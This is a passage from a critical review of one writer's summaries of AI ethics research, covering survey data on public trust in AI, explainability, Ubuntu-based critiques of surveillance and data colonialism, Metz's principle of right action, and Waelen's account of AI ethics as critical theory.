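| Would trust an automated message from their boss asking them to deposit money | 0% | 10% |
| Risk of trusting an automated diagnosis from an image (median, 0–10) | 5 | 7 |
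| Risk of following instructions from a trusted voice (median, 0–10) | 6.5 | 9 |
| Importance of explaining how an AI system decides (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 |

Wright does not answer the opening question, and the answer is not clear from the figures either. The public was more trusting than the students on four of the nine trust questions and less trusting on the other five. Wright highlights the driverless car, where the students were more trusting, but gives no percentages or sample sizes. The students' percentages in the paper fit 21 answers, not 25, so each student accounts for about five percentage points. A gap of 15 points between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

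The risk ratings show a clearer pattern, which Wright reports correctly. The students' median was never lower than the public's, and Crockett and colleagues found a statistically significant difference on four of the ten questions. None of the four differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten questions, although all four are in the same direction.

The comparison has another weakness. The study is about people without specialist knowledge of AI, but the museum visitors rated their understanding of it as highly as the students did, with a median of 4 out of 5. They were at an event called the Cybersecurity and AI Playground, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a better guide to British opinion because its sample represents the whole country. It also distinguishes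 between groups within the public, some of which have their own concerns about particular uses of AI.

Wright makes one clear mistake, putting the general statements on a scale from 0 to 10, which Crockett and colleagues used only for risk. The summary also omits the finding closest to Wright's own interests, that both groups strongly agreed educating people about AI would build trust. Wright spends several paragraphs arguing for such education and writes that the survey data "clearly demonstrated" what non-experts can contribute. The questionnaire could not show that, because it only recorded what people thought about AI. It is also uncertain whether education would build trust, since the computing students saw more risk than the public did.

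These remarks on education, including "one of my core beliefs", again appear in Key Insights. "Between the lines" contains fewer new ideas. Wright writes "I hold that" AI systems cannot generalise over the whole population, but Crockett and colleagues had already warned that one model may not suit everyone and that developers may need different models for different groups. They had also called for monitoring, as Wright does. Wright's more distinctive suggestion is that anyone evaluating an AI model should consider how ordinary people interact with it.

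### Explainability, in passing

None of Wright's known summaries is mainly about explainability, which comes up only briefly in the pieces on Democratic AI and public trust. Other people covered the subject for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Przemyslaw Grabowicz summarised a paper on fair and explainable machine learning two days before the Democratic AI piece appeared, and Ali El-Sharif wrote about explanations and discrimination law that June. *Transparency as design publicity* (Ganapini, 2021) is an earlier example.

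In the Democratic AI piece, Wright presents explainability and privacy as ways to reduce the danger from majorities, but Koster and colleagues discuss them separately from that danger. The researchers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds so that people could draw its rule as a simple chart and the system could not track individual players' actions. Having no memory makes the rule easier to understand, but people who understand a rule can still lose out under it. Including protection for minorities in the AI's goal would address the danger more directly.

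In the piece on trust, Wright correctly reports that the students cared somewhat less about explanations than the public did, but leaves out Crockett and colleagues' question about who explainable AI should be explainable to. An explanation that helps a company use a prediction may be of no use to someone whose health insurance application the company has turned down. The three organisations make a similar point about government, where publishing a system's source code is not a substitute for explaining the system in plain language to the people it affects. Computer Weekly quotes a case from their report in which even the agency using a system found the developers' meticulous documentation too long and too technical to use.

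## Ubuntu and critical theory as alternatives in AI ethics

In *Decolonizing AI with Sabelo Mhlambi*, a summary of a talk Mhlambi gave at Stanford, Wright (2022) opens the comments with "As a strong Ubuntu advocate myself". This interest goes back to Wright's earliest known summary, from July 2020, which covers Mhlambi's paper on Ubuntu and AI governance. Wright later summarised a lecture that turns Ubuntu into a moral theory, and a paper that treats AI ethics as a critical theory, which studies power in order to free people from domination. Two more summaries on theory cover work by the sociologist Ossewaarde (October 2021) and the paper on ethics and imitation (June 2022).

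### Personhood through other people

Mhlambi, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy from 2018 to 2020, argues against the belief that the ability to reason is what makes someone a person. On that belief, an individual has the quality or lacks it, whatever anyone else does. Ubuntu makes personhood depend on relations with others. As Wright presents it, the argument has five steps:

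1. People become persons by serving their community, and they have to keep doing so.
2. Ubuntu rests on three pillars that depend on one another: social progress, social harmony and human dignity.
3. Someone who damages a pillar can lose personhood, and can also regain it.
4. An algorithm that marginalises a community damages the pillars too.
5. Those who govern AI should therefore judge it by what it does to relations between people, and stop using rationality as the benchmark.

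The central maxim of Ubuntu is "a person is a person through other persons". Wright quotes it in the original language but translates it only as "a person is a person", omitting the words that express the philosophy, though the November 2021 summary has the full wording.

Step 3 needs more explanation than Wright gives it. If wrongdoers stop being persons, a community might think it could treat them however it liked. Wright notes only that the offender is still a person biologically, which doesn't settle how the community may treat them. In *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*, Metz (2019) offers a milder reading, in which people who lack ubuntu are missing human excellence. Calling someone "not a person" is then a harsh moral criticism, and the offender can keep the human dignity that step 2 protects.

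Wright also applies step 3 to machines, so that an AI system would lose its personhood by spying on people. It is odd to blame the system, since companies and police forces decide what to build and whom to watch. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Mhlambi was also a fellow, describes the paper as showing that the harms of automated decisions violate relational personhood. That description is about the people harmed, while much of Wright's summary is about whether the machine qualifies as a person.

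### Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism

Wright then turns to two practices that Mhlambi criticises. Surveillance capitalism is an economic system in which companies collect data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. Wright's definition omits profit, and Wright's example is predictive policing, which serves the state even when a company supplies the software. From an Ubuntu perspective, such systems reduce people to data points and treat them as separate from their community. People lose dignity, and the community is weaker without its members.

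In data colonialism, which Wright calls "data coloniality", data is taken from people with little power, much as colonial governments extracted resources. Colonisers in southern Africa created a demand for technology and justified it as progress. Companies likewise now look for new data for their algorithms and justify this in the name of computing. Wright predicts that marginalised communities will suffer because large technology companies will misunderstand their experience.

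The parallel is stronger in Wright's summary of the Stanford talk, because it deals with economics. Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, observed that the country had gained political but not economic independence. Mhlambi calls the present situation "corporate neocolonialism", in which foreign companies take more than they give, design systems at home and expect them to work everywhere. Some African governments complicate this picture by seeking out foreign surveillance systems.

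Wright links surveillance to dignity and harmony but never explains how surveillance or colonialism damages Ubuntu's remaining pillar, social progress. This matters because the colonisers and the companies both claimed progress as their justification, so an advocate of Ubuntu has to say what counts as progress and who decides.

### What the full summary leaves out

In the opening mini-summary, Wright promises a history of how rationality became the mark of a person, five critiques of AI, and a description of an Ubuntu internet. The full summary contains none of them. Wright discusses surveillance and colonialism in a long paragraph but doesn't say which of the five critiques they belong to, and never mentions the internet again.

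According to Mhlambi's own abstract, Western societies used rationality to decide who counted as a full person, and excluded people by race and sex. Mhlambi traces their free markets to the forced markets of colonialism. These inequalities shape the data from which AI systems learn, and because machines seem rational, people overlook how uncritically the machines copy discriminatory patterns. Without this history, a reader could miss that Mhlambi objects to rationality because it has been used to exclude people, not merely because it is incomplete as a standard.

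Wright also does not mention Mhlambi's view that building AI in line with Ubuntu would often be slow, because it takes time to find fairness and consensus. Mhlambi gave this view in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) publicised two months before the summary, and added, "But that's fine". A developer can at least act on this by delaying a release until the people affected have agreed to it.

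Wright attributes views to Mhlambi by name for most of the text, then stops. The paragraph on data colonialism ends with an instruction, that AI "is then to be governed accordingly". The last paragraph does not mention Mhlambi and concludes that "It's time to embrace the Ntu part of Ubuntu". By then Wright is advocating the idea, and the only sign of this change is the absence of Mhlambi's name.

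### What does Ubuntu change?

The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a post first published on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, describes a pattern in the literature on Ubuntu and AI. A writer lists problems such as bias, privacy and data colonialism, presents Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, and praises care, solidarity and harmony, but doesn't explain which decisions or institutions would be different.

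The 2020 summary fits this pattern closely. Wright diagnoses surveillance and data colonialism, introduces Ubuntu as "a defence" and asks for AI governance that puts human connectedness first, but identifies no rule, institution or decision that would change as a result. The criticism came five years after the summary, and a summariser can't add content that a source lacks. But Wright had promised an Ubuntu internet, which sounds like the sort of detail that was needed.

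The post also gives examples of writers who have done better, and the clearest example is about consent. If a company asks 1,000 people in a town for health data and 900 agree, it can use patterns in their data to draw conclusions about the other 100 and charge them more for insurance. On the view that privacy is each person's control over their own data, the company has wronged nobody, because it took nothing from those who refused. But if data is relational, the 100 have a complaint, and the town as a whole should have a say in the collection. Some authors therefore propose a data commons, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource.

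This reasoning would have fixed a weakness in Wright's summary. Wright condemns surveillance for destroying privacy but does not explain why a philosophy centred on the community would protect privacy, when a community might well claim a right to know a good deal about its members.

The reform may not need Ubuntu, since the post says that other relational approaches, including feminist ethics, lead to the same view of data. Ubuntu seems to add more on the environment. The post cites Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who treat environmental harm from AI as a breach of relations that include ancestors and future generations, an idea that would be hard to derive from consent or fairness. According to the post, even this work offers little on procedures. Mensah and van Wynsberghe also warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women. Wright never asks who holds power inside a community,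 although a consensus may only reflect the wishes of people others are afraid to contradict.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, is more sceptical, arguing that Ubuntu offers no clear, coherent and practicable framework for AI ethics. Yilma also questions the common assumption that Ubuntu is a pan-African system, as Mhlambi described it in a talk reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019). Yilma finds that recent African policies on AI rarely refer to Ubuntu. This is weak evidence against the philosophy itself, since governments ignore good ideas for many reasons, but it counts against presenting Ubuntu as the African position on AI.

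Others who see the problem want to keep Ubuntu and put it to greater use. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, warns of tokenism and wants to use Ubuntu to shift power. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, argue that the principle of autonomy, as AI ethics frameworks usually state it, misses harms that stem from colonisation. They draw on Ubuntu to propose a relational version of the principle.

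Wright comes closest to a practical proposal in the comments on the Stanford talk, calling for strategies developed "with and not for local communities". Wright does not say who would speak for a community or whether it could refuse. A reader could accept this proposal, like Wright's other calls for public participation, on ordinary democratic grounds.

### Metz's principle of right action

In a lecture at the University of Pretoria, which Wright summarised in November 2021, Thaddeus Metz looks for one principle that explains what all wrong actions have in common. His principle, given in *The importance of Ubuntu for Moral and Political Philosophy* (2018), is that acts are right insofar as they respect individuals for their capacity to take part in communal relationships.

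Such communal relationships require both identity and solidarity. Identity is a sense of togetherness, in which people think of themselves as "we" and coordinate what they do. Solidarity is caring about how other people's lives go and helping them for their sake. One can exist without the other, as when business partners coordinate smoothly without caring about each other, or a donor cares about flood victims abroad without sharing any project with them.

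The word "capacity" extends the principle to people who have no such relationships, such as hermits, who could still commune with others. Wright keeps the word in one guideline but omits it from the next, where an act is wrong if it fails to honour "those that commune or be communed with". Taken literally, that would exclude anyone whom nobody has yet befriended.

Wright lists three consequences of the principle. People must not divide others into "us" and "them", they must go out of their way to relate communally, and they should put existing ties before strangers. The first and third are in tension. One can reconcile them by saying that people must not mistreat outsiders but should help those close to them first. Wright does not discuss this tension, which matters for data colonialism because the people harmed are usually strangers to those who profit.

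Wright illustrates Ubuntu with two of Metz's examples and compares it with two Western theories, utilitarianism and Kantianism. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, and Kantians by whether the actions respect people as rational beings with equal dignity.

| Example | Theory | Wright's version | Standard account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the rich should help the poor | Utilitarian | Poverty harms the individual | Poverty lowers well-being, and money usually does more good for the poor than for the rich |
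| | Kantian | The poor are less free to choose | Respect for others includes a duty to help them; loss of freedom is one reason to do so |
| Saving one's mother or a young stranger | Utilitarian | The stranger, who probably uses fewer resources | Often the stranger, who probably has more years to live, though effects on other people also count |
| | Kantian | Choose at random, because both have equal dignity | Both lives have equal worth, but Kant allowed people to do more for those close to them |

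The answers on poverty are short but fair. They also match Metz's abstract for the lecture, in which he says that Western philosophers have explained wrongness by harm or by damage to autonomy. The answers on rescue are less reliable. They put a stranger's use of resources before the years of life at stake, which is odd, and a lottery is only one possible Kantian answer. Metz's theory still differs from Kant's, because Kant permits people to favour their mothers, whereas for Metz the long relationship with a mother is itself a reason to save her.

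Wright writes that Ubuntu reaches "similar conclusions" to the Western theories by different reasoning. That is true of the poverty example, but in Wright's account of the rescue, the three theories give three different answers. The rescue is the better example for anyone who doubts that Ubuntu changes anything, because there it changes who lives. The summary therefore avoids the fault that *Beyond a buzzword* describes, at least as moral philosophy. The summary does not mention AI, so readers of an AI ethics site have to work out how to apply it.

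In Wright's account of Ubuntu, poverty is wrong because the poor have nothing to give to others. This is unconvincing as the only reason, since a starving person has more urgent complaints than being unable to be generous. A more direct reason is that rich people who ignore the poor fail to care about how poor people's lives go. That reason follows from solidarity, which Wright explained a few paragraphs earlier but does not use here.

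More seriously, Wright labels Metz's conclusions simply "Ubuntu" without explaining that the theory is Metz's own. *We should not restrict our intellectual resources to one tradition* (Panyane, 2021), a university report on the lecture, quotes Metz as saying that the goal was to "draw selectively on appealing facets" of African moral thought, not to represent how African philosophers or peoples have understood ubuntu.

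Philosophers dispute the label. In *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, Futter argues that Metz's method distorts ubuntu if the word names a virtue. Futter tries the method on *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal of self-control and soundness of mind, and concludes that the method can't establish whether such a word means one basic virtue among several, the most basic one, or virtue as a whole. Metz's disclaimer is a partial answer, because a theory can't misreport what ubuntu means if it isn't meant to report it. But this weakens the theory's claim to represent African thought, which is a large part of its appeal in AI ethics.

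Other philosophers would give up on ubuntu altogether. Matolino and Kwindingwi argued that conditions in South Africa no longer justify appeals to it, and criticised how political elites invoke it. Metz replied to them in *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014). Wright mentions neither dispute.

In "Between the lines", Wright says that discussions in the West can get "stuck in the conventional ways of thinking" and that Ubuntu offers a welcome new perspective. Metz made a similar point in the lecture, calling it "foolish" to neglect non-Western cultures. Wright also praises Metz for not forcing Ubuntu on the audience, and says the aim was not to show that it was better than other theories. The lecture abstract makes a stronger claim, describing Ubuntu's implications as attractive compared with those of the dominant Western philosophies. Wright ends by calling an Ubuntu perspective "beneficial",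 which goes further than the rest of the comment, but does not name a benefit.

### AI ethics as a study of power

Wright's *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* (2022) summarises Rosalie Waelen's paper of the same name. Waelen starts with the lists of principles that governments, companies and researchers have drawn up for AI. She cites a comparison of 84 such documents, in which 73 included transparency and only six included solidarity, one of the two parts of Metz's communal relationship. Critics object that the principles are too abstract to guide action, pay little attention to politics and have no common aim.

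Waelen finds the common aim in critical theory. The tradition began in the 1930s with the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who took from Marx the idea that philosophy should change the world as well as interpret it. Critical theorists start from what is wrong with existing society and share no single blueprint for an ideal one. They want emancipation, which means overcoming domination, and empowerment, or widening what people are able to do. Wright explains the method well but leaves out the history and uses "emancipation" and "empowerment" almost interchangeably.

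Power is the central concept because domination and empowerment are both matters of power. Waelen combines four views of it, which a bank's automated loan system can illustrate:

- Dispositional power is a capacity. An applicant who knows why the bank said no is better able to challenge the decision.
- Episodic power is the use of power by one party over another, as when the bank turns the applicant down.
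- Systemic power lies in laws, norms and institutions, such as lending practices that have left some groups with poor credit records.
- Constitutive power shapes the people subject to it. Applicants may start to live in whatever way they think the system rewards.

Wright's description of the last, "power's effect over individuals", is too loose to tell it apart from the others.

Waelen then restates the principles in these terms. Transparency and privacy give people the power to know and control what happens to their data, while justice, accountability and trust protect them against the power of others. Wright reports this list accurately but omits the power analysis that Waelen wants people to do with it. They would examine how a new system limits people's agency or freedom, and so might find problems that no principle covers. Without this practical step, Wright's statement that critical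 theory makes the goals "more tangible" has little support.

A power analysis alone can't distinguish acceptable power from domination. An auditor who inspects a company's algorithm has power over the company, for example, and most people would approve. Making the distinction requires a moral standard, and Waelen concedes that critical theory is not a complete theory of right and wrong. In *Politicizing Data*, Asaro (2023) sees weaknesses in any attempt to examine power from an ethical perspective and calls for theories based on social values and systemic power. Waelen does include systemic power, but explains transparency and privacy mainly in terms of what an individual can know and control. Mühlhoff (2025) agrees with Waelen that AI ethics should ally itself with critical theories, and includes postcolonial studies and Black feminism among them.

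In a comment on the paper, Wright thanks Waelen for noting non-Western views of power, including "my personal favourite Ubuntu", which Wright believes "ties nicely" into critical theory's focus on humanity. But Waelen mentions Ubuntu as part of an objection that an AI ethics based on Daoism, Confucianism or Ubuntu might focus less on individual emancipation and empowerment, or perhaps not at all. Wright therefore treats a possible exception to Waelen's thesis as support for it. Waelen answers the objection with guidelines from South Korea, China and Japan, which leaves the African case open.

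Wright could have defended the link between Ubuntu and critical theory by pointing out that Mhlambi's account of colonialism is about power and that Waelen counts post-colonial thought as critical theory in the broad sense. But he would also have to address privacy, which Waelen understands as an individual's control over information, an idea that relational critics reject.
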